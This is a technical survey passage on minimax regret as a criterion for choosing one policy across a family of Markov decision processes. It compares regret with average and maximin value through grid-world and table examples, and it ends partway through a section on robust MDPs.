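# Worst-case regret for one policy across many tasks

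## Tasks, policies, regret and hazard states

Worst-case regret is a way to judge a single policy across many tasks. The policy's regret in a task is the best result attainable there minus the result the policy gets, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the tasks. The idea comes from decision theory. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit it to Savage, who suggested the criterion without endorsing it. They develop a version for decisions that an agent takes step by step, as in reinforcement learning.

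### One task, and a family of them

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in task $M$ is the expected total of its discounted rewards $r_t$:

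$$V(M,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

$V^*(M)$ is the largest value that any policy attains in $M$. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, also favours reaching a goal sooner. When episodes are short, one can omit discounting by setting $\gamma=1$.

A family of tasks is a finite set $\mathcal{M}=\{M_1,\dots,M_n\}$ of MDPs with the same states and actions. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) use a definition that allows the members to differ in transitions, rewards and starting states. Families in which only the goal moves are a narrow case. Other papers use "uncertain MDP", "multi-environment MDP" and "multi-model MDP" for much the same object.

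Here is a small family of tasks, similar to the Frozen Lake grids on which Lutz and colleagues test their algorithm. An agent starts at S and has to reach G. The centre cell is a wall, so the agent must go around it on the left or the right.

```
 .  G  .
 L  #  R
 .  S  .
```

In one task, cell L is a hole in the ice and cell R is solid; in the other, the two are swapped. The agent sees only the cell it stands on. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discounting, so a policy's value is its probability of reaching G. The optimal value is $V^*=1$ in both tasks.

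Stepping into the hole takes the agent to a state, "fallen", that it cannot leave. This is a hazard state, which the policy must avoid because entering it is harmful or cannot be undone. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) express this requirement as a safety objective, measured by the probability that a run never leaves a fixed set of safe states. This probability is separate from the value, since an agent that never moves from S is perfectly safe but earns nothing.

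### Regret in symbols

The definition has three layers. The regret of a policy in one task is

$$\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)=V^*(M)-V(M,\pi),$$

its worst-case regret over the family is $\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)$, and the minimax regret of the family is the smallest worst-case regret that any allowed policy achieves:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\bigl(V^*(M)-V(M,\pi)\bigr)$$

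where $\Pi$ is the class of allowed policies. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. One player picks a policy, and then an adversary, who knows the policy, picks the task in which it falls furthest short. The same policy has to face every task, but the comparator (the policy it is measured against) changes from task to task and is always the best one for that task.

In the grid world the numbers come out as follows.

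| Policy | Value, hole at L | Value, hole at R | Worst-case regret | Worst chance of falling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stay at S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent does not know the task, no policy has a lower worst-case regret than the coin toss. The two tasks look identical until the agent steps on L or R, so its chance of trying L first is the same in both tasks, and so is its chance of trying R first. These two chances add up to at most 1, so the policy's values in the two tasks also add up to at most 1. Its two regrets therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more.

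All of this assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing in every task. If one task gives a reward of 100 for success and another gives 1, the first will usually determine the worst case. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem for worst-case value in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*. When several experts each supply a model, an expert who happens to use large rewards can bias the resulting policy, so the paper recommends that the experts first calibrate their rewards to one scale.

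### What the policy knows about its task

The tasks in the grid world no longer conflict if the agent knows where the hole is. Suppose the policy receives a task label $i$ along with the state, as in the multi-task setting of *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026). Let $\pi^*_i$ be an optimal policy for task $M_i$. Then the single policy $\pi(a\mid s,i)=\pi^*_i(a\mid s)$ has zero regret in every task, so the minimax regret is zero however many tasks there are and however much they differ.

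So with labelled tasks the criterion matters only if something stops the policy from being this lookup table. One possible obstacle is a limit on the policy class. Lutz and colleagues assume that the true task becomes known shortly before execution, but that the operator can prepare only $k$ policies in advance, because staff must practise each one or a regulator must approve it. On their smallest Frozen Lake family (a 4×4 grid with seven hole layouts), the best single policy has a worst-case regret of 1.00, and preparing two policies reduces this to zero. The other obstacle is incomplete learning. Corrado and colleagues train one neural network on all the tasks, and the network may have too little capacity or may not have mastered the harder tasks yet. The "conflicting" tasks they mention must conflict over shared parameters, since tasks don't conflict under an unrestricted labelled policy.

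At the other extreme, the task stays hidden throughout. Regan and Boutilier consider this case with a user's reward function as the unknown. The transitions don't depend on what the user wants, so the agent learns nothing about the reward function from watching the states. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction".

In a case between these two, the task is hidden but the agent can infer it. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a therapy for two patient populations that no test can tell apart beforehand, where the doctor can still adjust the treatment to how the patient responds. They write that the environment "may be discovered during interaction but not necessarily".

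A small change to the grid world shows how inference can reduce regret. We add an action "look" at S that carries the agent into the west side cell if the hole is at L and the east one if it is at R. Both side cells lead only back to S. A policy that looks, remembers which cell it saw and then takes the solid side reaches G every time, so its worst-case regret is 0, compared with 1/2 for the coin toss. With a discount of $\gamma=0.9$, its worst-case regret rises to about 0.139. The direct route reaches G on the fourth move, for a return of $0.9^3\approx 0.729$, while looking first adds two moves and reduces the return to $0.9^5\approx 0.590$. No policy can have a lower worst-case regret, because the comparator knows the task from the start and never needs to look.

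Bovy and colleagues treat the hidden task as a hidden part of the state. They build a larger model in which each state pairs an ordinary state with a task index. An adversary chooses the index at the start, and the agent observes only what it could observe in the original model. The result is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the standard model for acting on incomplete information, except that it has no prior probability over the hidden part.

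### Which policies are allowed

For any single MDP $M$, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, which means a fixed table with one action per state. $V^*(M)$ is therefore the same whether or not the comparator may use memory and randomness. When one policy is judged across several tasks, however, the minimax regret depends on whether that policy may use memory and, separately, on whether it may randomize.

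Randomisation can lower a policy's worst-case regret. Every deterministic policy in the original grid world has a worst-case regret of 1, and one coin toss halves it. Raskin and Sankur have a similar example, in which only a policy that randomises between two actions reaches the target with probability 0.5 in both environments. Lutz and colleagues still consider only deterministic policies, mainly because that leaves a finite set to search, and they judge the restriction mild on their benchmarks. This seems right for sets of several policies, which often reach zero regret anyway, but the restriction looks less mild for a single policy. On the 4×4 Frozen Lake, there are two policies such that at least one is optimal in every layout, so tossing a coin to choose between them before the start would give at least half the best value everywhere. If the benchmark keeps its usual reward of 1 at the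 goal and 0 elsewhere, the worst-case regret would be at most 0.5, compared with 1.00 for the best deterministic policy.

A policy may also be allowed memory, and how much this helps depends on how the tasks differ. If they share their transitions and differ only in rewards that the agent does not observe, memory adds nothing once randomisation is allowed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and later work treat such a family as one MDP with several objectives, where a policy is judged by its list of values, one per objective. According to *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), policies that depend only on the current state and the time reach every Pareto-optimal list (one in which no value can rise without another falling) that history-dependent policies reach, though deterministic ones may miss some. Regret on each task is a fixed number minus the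 policy's value, so the result also holds for regret. Without randomisation, even letting the policy depend on the time as well as the state can help. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example in which deterministic policies that vary with time do at least as well on every objective as the best deterministic policies that do not, and better on some.

If the transitions differ, the history carries evidence about the task that a memoryless policy cannot use. In the grid world with the "look" action, a memoryless policy returns to S with no record of what it saw, so it still cannot get its regret below 1/2. Sometimes no finite amount of memory is enough to match the best policy. In another example from Raskin and Sankur, the agent repeats an action whose odds differ between two environments until chance takes it to a fork where the right turn depends on the environment.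 The best policy counts the outcomes and turns according to whichever environment made them more likely. Because the count has no upper limit, no policy with finite memory does as well. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) constructs families with $2n$ environments in which any policy that is certain to succeed in all of them needs at least $2^n$ memory states, in effect one for each set of environments it has not yet ruled out.

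There are still reasons to exclude memory. Lutz and colleagues do so because a policy that identifies its task and then branches is really several policies, which would make their limit of $k$ meaningless. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses only deterministic policies without memory of the history because they are easier to compute, analyse and deploy. History-dependent policies can do better in principle, but the paper reports that the ones existing algorithms found did worse. The choice of policy class also affects how hard the computation is. For the related problem of maximising the worst value, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, obtain different complexity classes for policies that use the whole history and those that use only the latest observation and the time.

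A minimax regret value therefore means little unless we know $\Pi$. In the grid world with the "look" action, minimax regret is 1 for deterministic memoryless policies, 1/2 for randomised memoryless policies and 0 for policies with memory.

### The other meaning of "regret"

In much of reinforcement learning theory, "regret" instead describes a learning algorithm. As Murphy explains, it is the total reward that the learner forgoes while learning, compared with an optimal policy for the true task. The main question is how fast this cumulative regret grows.

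A policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret can still have much higher cumulative regret than a learner. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 episodes of the same task in the grid world, without the "look" action. It tries the left side in the first episode, falls, and goes right in every later episode. Its cumulative regret is 1, and its final policy has no regret in that task. The fixed coin-toss policy, which has the smallest possible worst-case regret, loses half a point per episode on average, or about 500 points in all. However, the learner has to fall into the hole once to learn to go right, so it can't use what it learned if a fall cannot be undone.

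Both senses can appear in one paper. Corrado and colleagues minimise the largest gap between a target return and the return achieved, which is worst-case regret in the first sense when the targets are the best attainable returns. Their convergence proof assumes a learner with low regret in the second sense. Below, "regret" without a qualifier means the regret of a fixed policy.

### What people disagree about

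Researchers agree on the definitions but differ on which criterion to use. Regan and Boutilier prefer worst-case regret because they find worst-case value too conservative, while Bovy and colleagues maximise the worst value. Corrado and colleagues describe the average over tasks as the standard objective in multi-task learning.

In the table above, staying at S and always going left have the same worst-case regret, although staying never causes a fall and going left always does in one of the tasks. A penalty for falling separates them, but the best policy then depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of $c$ and no "look" action, the coin toss has a worst-case regret of $(1+c)/2$ and staying put still has 1, so staying put becomes the better policy once $c$ exceeds 1. One could instead cap the chance of falling at, say, 10%. The best policy then goes left a tenth of the time, right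 a tenth of the time and otherwise stays at S, for a worst-case regret of 0.9.

It is also unclear how well anyone can compute this number. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time, though their algorithm solves many small ones exactly. Larger problems require estimates, and regret is hard to estimate because it depends on $V^*(M)$, which is rarely known in advance. Corrado and colleagues use the highest return seen so far instead. If training on a task has stalled at a poor level, that substitute can be too low, making the estimated regret small even though the true regret is large.

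## The case for minimising the largest regret

### From Savage to Markov decision processes

Savage proposed the criterion in 1951, in a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. As Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, Wald had treated statistics as a game in which the statistician picks a decision rule and Nature picks the true state of the world. A cautious statistician picks the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Savage restated this in terms of acts, states and income, and defined an act's loss as the gap between its income and the best income possible in the true state. If we replace acts with policies and states with tasks, this loss is the regret defined earlier.

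Savage had doubts about the rule. He thought a single person always has some opinion about how likely each state is, and should act on it. He saw the rule as one for groups whose members have to act together but disagree about the probabilities. In 1954 he also gave a reason to prefer regret to plain income, which is that someone who maximises the worst-case income may choose to ignore even extensive information. Sadler (2015) discusses this argument in *Minimax and the value of information*.

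*Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) brought the criterion to MDPs. It studied an agent that must choose its strategy before learning the true reward parameters, and compared that strategy with the best one for an agent that already knows them. Regan and Boutilier worked on the same kind of problem. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) later covered tasks that differ in both costs and transitions.

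Regan and Boutilier build up minimax regret in the same three stages as the earlier definition, but they describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\mathbf f$, which lists the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. If $\mathbf r$ lists the corresponding rewards, the policy's value is the product $\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf f$. With $\mathcal F$ for the occupancy measures that policies can produce and $\mathcal R$ for the reward functions held possible, minimax regret is

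$$\min_{\mathbf f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{\mathbf r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\mathbf g\in\mathcal F}\;(\mathbf g-\mathbf f)\cdot\mathbf r.$$

Reading from right to left, we first find the best rival $\mathbf g$ for one reward function, then the reward function that makes the gap largest, and then the policy that makes this largest gap as small as possible. The calculation also produces a "witness", which is the reward function where the policy's gap is largest, together with the rival that beats it there. A designer can then consider whether that reward function is possible.

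Suppose the chosen policy $\pi$ has a worst-case regret of $\delta$. Then for every task $M$ in the family and every other policy $\pi'$,

$$V(M,\pi')\;\le\;V^*(M)\;\le\;V(M,\pi)+\delta.$$

If a policy's largest regret across a family of tasks is at most $\delta$, no other policy could have done better by more than $\delta$, whichever of those tasks turns out to be real. This guarantee doesn't require probabilities for the tasks, but it doesn't cover tasks outside the family. It is also relative, so a policy with low regret still does badly in a task where even the best policy does badly.

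### Three policies and three tasks

The table below has three tasks, T1 to T3, and three policies. We leave aside random mixtures of the policies.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | Average value | Worst value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best attainable | 10 | 10 | 2 | | | |
| A | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.67 | 0 | 3 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The uniform average picks A, minimax regret picks R, and maximin value picks M.

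The argument for R over M is that choosing M gives too much weight to T3, where no policy gets more than 2. M gets 2 more than R in T3 but 5 less in each of the other tasks. Regan and Boutilier like regret because it penalises a policy in a task only if some other policy does better in that same task. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make a similar argument about infrastructure investment. If one scenario is a disaster under every plan, minimising the worst cost means picking the plan that is least bad in that scenario, even if the plans hardly differ there.

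They also point out that some costs depend on the scenario but not on the decision. For example, under a worst-cost rule, the cost of building hydrogen infrastructure could determine how much electricity generation to build, although the two are unrelated. The same thing happens in the table if every policy gets the same bonus in T3, say on the first step. A bonus of 10 switches the maximin value choice from M to R, and a bonus of 13 switches it to A. The bonus is no reason to prefer one policy to another, and the worst-case regrets stay at 7, 3 and 8.

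Savage's point about information also applies here. Suppose a fourth policy gives up 0.1 of value to find out which task it is in and then acts optimally, so its values are 9.9, 9.9 and 1.9. Maximin value still selects M, because 1.9 is less than 2. Minimax regret selects the informed policy, whose regret is 0.1 in every task. Sadler notes that Parmigiani later criticised minimax regret for ignoring information as well. That can't be a problem when the information fully identifies the task, as it does here. A policy that gives up $c$ for such information has a regret of at most $c$ in every task, so minimax regret never selects a policy with a larger worst-case regret. This guarantee doesn't extend to partial information.

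The argument for R over A is weaker, because A is better in two of the three tasks. If T3 comes up with probability $p$, A has the higher expected value whenever $p$ is below 3/8, so anyone who knows that T3 is rare should pick A. However, A has the higher uniform average only because T3 gets a weight of 1/3, which is just under the threshold. T1 and T2 have identical values in the table, so a designer could easily have counted them as one task. T3 would then get a weight of 1/2, and R would have the higher average, by 3.5 to 2.5. Minimax regret selects R in both cases, because copies of a task don't change a maximum. This seems like an advantage when the number of similar tasks in a family depends on arbitrary choices made in assembling it.

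The choice of which tasks to include still matters a lot. Without T3, A has zero regret and is chosen. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under some convexity and uniqueness conditions, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the minimax answer for a decision consisting of $n$ continuous quantities, however many scenarios the planner included. This holds for worst cost as well as for regret. They conclude that minimax methods often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

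They also ran a small numerical comparison with two equally likely scenarios, three possible decisions and costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.3286. The lowest average cost any rule could reach here is 0.325, so minimising the largest regret closes about four-fifths of the gap between minimising the worst cost and the best possible rule. This is mild evidence, since the costs in real tasks are not independent random numbers.

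Minimax regret appeals to public planners partly because they want a rule that nobody can accuse of favouring one firm, and it doesn't require them to defend a set of probabilities. Rigter and colleagues recommend it for areas such as medicine, where regulators have to examine a fixed policy before anyone uses it. Kurtz and van Parys question whether it is cautious enough for such uses, calling regret "inherently optimistic" in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026).

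### Regret depends on the available alternatives

The oldest objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody chooses. Suppose policy X has values 8 and 2 on two tasks, and policy Y has values 4 and 5. Minimax regret selects X, whose largest regret is 3, over Y, whose largest regret is 4. Adding policy Z, with values 0 and 10, raises the largest regret to 8 for X and 5 for Y, so minimax regret then selects Y.

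| Policy | Values | Worst-case regret without Z | Worst-case regret with Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 8, 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Y | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 0, 10 | | 8 |

Without Z, the criterion picks X. With Z available, it picks Y, because Z raises the best attainable value in the second task from 5 to 10 and X falls furthest short of that value. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should change the choice only if the new option is the one chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking of the options can describe such choices, whereas one can always describe the choices made by rules based on the worst expected value.

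Comparing policies in pairs by worst-case regret can even produce a cycle. Suppose three policies have values (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) across three tasks. If only the first two are available, the first has a worst-case regret of 1 and the second has 2, so the first wins. By the same reasoning, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the only best one in some scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax regret choice. For example, we can add a policy W with values −10, −10 and 20 to the table of three policies. W might enter a code that opens a safe in T3 but sets off an alarm in T1 and T2. The worst-case regrets become 25 for A, 20 for R, 18 for M and 20 for W, so the choice moves from R to M.

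Firms that compete for contracts could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the planner builds projects X and Y if project Z is not on offer, but only Y if it is, even though Z is never built. Their concern is practical, since the operator of Britain's electricity network uses this kind of analysis to decide which reinforcements to start. They also consider measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes the result harder to manipulate with a single extreme proposal.

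Replacing the maximum with some other function of the regrets doesn't fix the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, minimising any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets that satisfies the independence condition amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. So anyone who wants regret without probabilities has to accept some dependence on the menu.

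Defenders reply that the dependence is limited. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can change the choice between the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one task. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar, better one look attractive. Z can change the choice because it raises the best attainable result in the second task to 10. Anderson and Zachary report that Stoye found a set of eight axioms, including a version of this condition, that only minimax regret satisfies. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the weaker condition and adds axioms that single out a dynamically consistent version of the criterion, which roughly means that a plan made in advance stays the right one as observations arrive. These results show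 that the criterion is coherent, though they can't persuade anyone who rejects the axioms.

Maximin value also violates independence, a condition that many people find reasonable. Under independence, mixing every option with the same third option should not change the choice. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that the worst-expected-value rule fails this condition. For example, let P have values 1 and 1 in two tasks, and let Q have values 0 and 4. Maximin value picks P. If a fair coin then decides whether the chosen policy runs or a backup policy with values 4 and 0 runs instead, P has expected values of 2.5 and 0.5, Q has 2 and 2, and maximin value picks Q. The backup is the same whichever policy is chosen, so it's hard to see why it should matter. Minimax regret picks Q both times, because the coin halves every regret.

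A further reply is that the comparator in an MDP already ranges over every policy that the states and actions allow, so nobody can add to the menu just by suggesting a rival. The menu does effectively change if a designer adds an action, or if the best attainable value is only an estimate and someone discovers a better policy for one task. In the second case, changing the choice seems right, because the better policy existed all along.

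This reply doesn't fully deal with W. An agent that can't tell which task it is in has little use for W, but the existence of W still changes the choice from R to M. Restricting the comparator to policies that don't know the task doesn't help, because W enters the code in every task and so is already such a policy. The objection is therefore strongest in families where some tasks contain large rewards that only a lucky or informed agent could collect.

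### Regret depends on the reward scale

The second objection is that regret relies on a common reward scale. Multiplying all the values in T3 by a factor $k$ changes the worst-case regrets to $7k$ for A, the larger of 3 and $2k$ for R, and 8 for M. Minimax regret then picks A when $k$ is below 3/7, R when it is between 3/7 and 4, and M when it is above 4. If the reward in T3 has no natural unit, the choice between the three policies depends largely on the scale chosen by whoever wrote the reward function.

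The uniform average also depends on how the tasks are scaled, so this dependence is not a reason to prefer it. With the same rescaling, the average picks A for $k$ below 1.2, R for $k$ between 1.2 and 5, and M above that. Maximin value picks M for every positive $k$ here, but only because M is the only policy with a positive value in T3. In general it also needs a common scale. So all three criteria need somebody to decide how much a point in one task is worth in another.

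Two common variants of regret remove the scale. Normalised regret divides the regret in each task by the distance between the best value and some low reference value $V_{\text{low}}$, such as the value of the worst available policy. Multiplicative regret divides the regret by the best value, so it measures the fraction of the attainable value that the policy misses.

| Form | Regret in one task | Unaffected by rescaling a task's rewards | Unaffected by adding a constant to a task's values | Choice in the table |
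| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | $V^*-V$ | No | Yes | R |
| Normalised | $(V^*-V)/(V^*-V_{\text{low}})$ | Yes | Yes | R |
| Multiplicative | $1-V/V^*$ | Yes | No | M |

Normalised regret looks like the best of the three. It picks R, whose worst case is 0.375, compared with 1 for both A and M. But its low reference value introduces a new kind of menu dependence. Suppose we add a terrible policy with values 2, 2 and −98, which is never better than M. The range in T3 grows from 7 to 100, and A's worst normalised regret falls from 1 to 0.07. The criterion now picks A instead of R, so the decoy effect, which additive regret avoids, returns. A fixed reference, such as the value of a policy that acts at random, avoids this but is somewhat arbitrary.

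Multiplicative regret selects M because R gets none of the attainable value in T3. If every policy again gets the bonus of 10 in T3, the choice changes to R. Multiplicative regret therefore makes sense only if zero is a meaningful value and the best value is positive. Both hold when the value is the probability of reaching a goal. Multiplicative regret then also gives weight to difficult goals. If even the best policy succeeds only 1% of the time, a policy that never succeeds has an additive regret of just 0.01 but a multiplicative regret of 1.

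### What low regret over many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use multiplicative regret to define what it means for an agent to be general. They consider a finite environment with fixed transitions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The tasks differ only in their goals, and the agent is told its goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent is general, up to depth $n$ and with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$

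$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

This bounds worst-case multiplicative regret over a family of labelled tasks, on which a lookup table of optimal policies would have no regret. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query a low-regret policy with different goals can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

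The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. In both, it has to return to $s$ and try $a$ a total of $n$ times. It succeeds in the first way if the outcome is $s'$ at most $r$ times, and in the second way if the outcome is $s'$ more than $r$ times. The second way is more likely to succeed when $r$ is small, and the first when $r$ is large. An optimal agent switches from the second to the first when $r$ passes the median number of times $s'$ occurs, which is about $p(n+1)$. So the switching point gives $p$ to within roughly $1/n$. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be.

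For $n>1$, the resulting estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, the error is at most about 0.075. The error bound shrinks as $n$ grows, even if $\delta$ is large, so an agent that often fails at very long goals but still satisfies the regret bound must encode an accurate model. The result depends on goals longer than one step, because Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step while its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

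The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state. It isn't really an argument for minimising worst-case regret either, because a low average regret may have much the same effect. Richens and colleagues tested this on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the bound.

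Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that agents competent on every goal are the wrong thing to study. They prove that if a suboptimal deterministic policy chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone, then for any $\delta$ below 1 it violates the regret bound on some deep enough goal. Roughly, this is because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 95% as likely as the best policy to complete a step is less than half as likely to complete 14 independent repetitions of it. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it means that worst-case multiplicative regret over goals of unlimited depth can't distinguish a slightly imperfect agent from a useless one.

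Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. For each transition they construct goals whose best success probability depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices fit a regret bound on those goals. If they do, and $\delta$ is below 0.5, the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

Lu and colleagues report an error bound of 0.67% at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. The new bound isn't always lower, because its second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is about half the old bound at $n=100$ (0.037 against 0.075) but larger at $n=1000$ (0.032 against 0.024). The new result is therefore most useful for agents that are nearly optimal on goals of moderate depth.

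Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. Although these are only two tasks, they illustrate how an agent can have low regret on some goals and very high regret on others in the same environment.

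The main limitation is that certification requires the true transition probability or a good independent estimate of it, which Lu and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or logged data. They also prove that behaviour alone is not enough outside the certified region, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An auditor can therefore use the method to check what an agent has learned about transitions the auditor already understands, but not to discover unknown ones.

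## The case for maximising the worst value

The main rival to minimax regret asks only how little a policy might deliver, regardless of what was achievable. It takes the policy's lowest value across the tasks and picks the policy for which this is highest:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;V(M,\pi)$$

This number is the maximin value of the family. A policy that attains it has at least that expected return, whichever task turns out to be real.

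### Harm and unknown optima

The simplest argument for maximising the worst value is that gains in other tasks can't make up for some harms. In the earlier table of three policies, minimax regret picks R over M, even though R's value in task T3 is 0. If any value below 1 means that a patient dies or a firm goes bankrupt, M is the only acceptable policy, despite R's gains in the other two tasks.

A supporter of regret can answer that the rewards are wrong if they don't reflect how bad the low outcomes are. Suppose we subtract a further 10 from every value below 1 in T3. The worst-case regrets become 17 for A, 12 for R and 8 for M, so minimax regret picks M too. The argument from harm is therefore strongest when nobody can say how bad the low outcomes are, for example because people can't agree on a number for a death.

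Rigter (2022) argues in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that passengers and regulators won't be reassured to hear that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes, and would rather know that it acts conservatively even in unlikely situations. This is a good argument against judging a policy by its average, but it doesn't favour maximin value over minimax regret, since neither criterion needs probabilities and both give unlikely tasks full weight.

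Maximin value has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing the best attainable value $V^*(M)$. We can estimate a policy's value in a task by running it there, and the estimate remains valid even if someone later finds a better policy for that task.

### An example with unknown rewards

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies maximin value to an agent that knows the transitions but not the reward function. The agent sees an expert's policy and assumes that this policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal under the true rewards. This rules out some reward functions, and the agent picks the policy whose worst value over the remaining ones is highest.

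In their example there are two routes and two basic reward functions.

| Route | Value under $w_1$ | Value under $w_2$ | Worst value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The expert takes the top route, which is the best route under $w_1$ but falls short of the best by 20 under $w_2$. With $\epsilon=25$, both reward functions remain possible. A method required to do at least as well as the expert under both has to take the top route, because the bottom one is worse under $w_1$. Maximin value selects the bottom route, which guarantees a value of 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

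The example is a good argument against imitating the expert but a weaker one against minimax regret, because the bottom route also has the smaller worst-case regret. The two criteria select different policies if the agent may randomise. Under minimax regret, the agent then takes the top route a third of the time, which lowers the worst-case regret to 6.7 but also lowers the guaranteed value to 83.3, whereas under maximin value it never takes the top route. Even without randomisation, an agent using minimax regret would switch to the top route if that route were worth more than 110 under $w_1$.

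Huang and colleagues prove that one can find the maximin policy in polynomial time in this setting, given an exact solver for ordinary MDPs. They are less keen on applying the criterion to uncertain transitions because they think doing so leads to very pessimistic policies.

### The robust Bellman equation

Most work on maximin value in MDPs concerns uncertain transitions. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) trace the robust MDP model to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and to work by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

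In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation says that the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The robust version adds an adversary, usually called nature, which picks the worst transition at each step:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ is the uncertainty set, the set of possible distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. To solve the equation, we start with any guess for $V$, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the new guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds.

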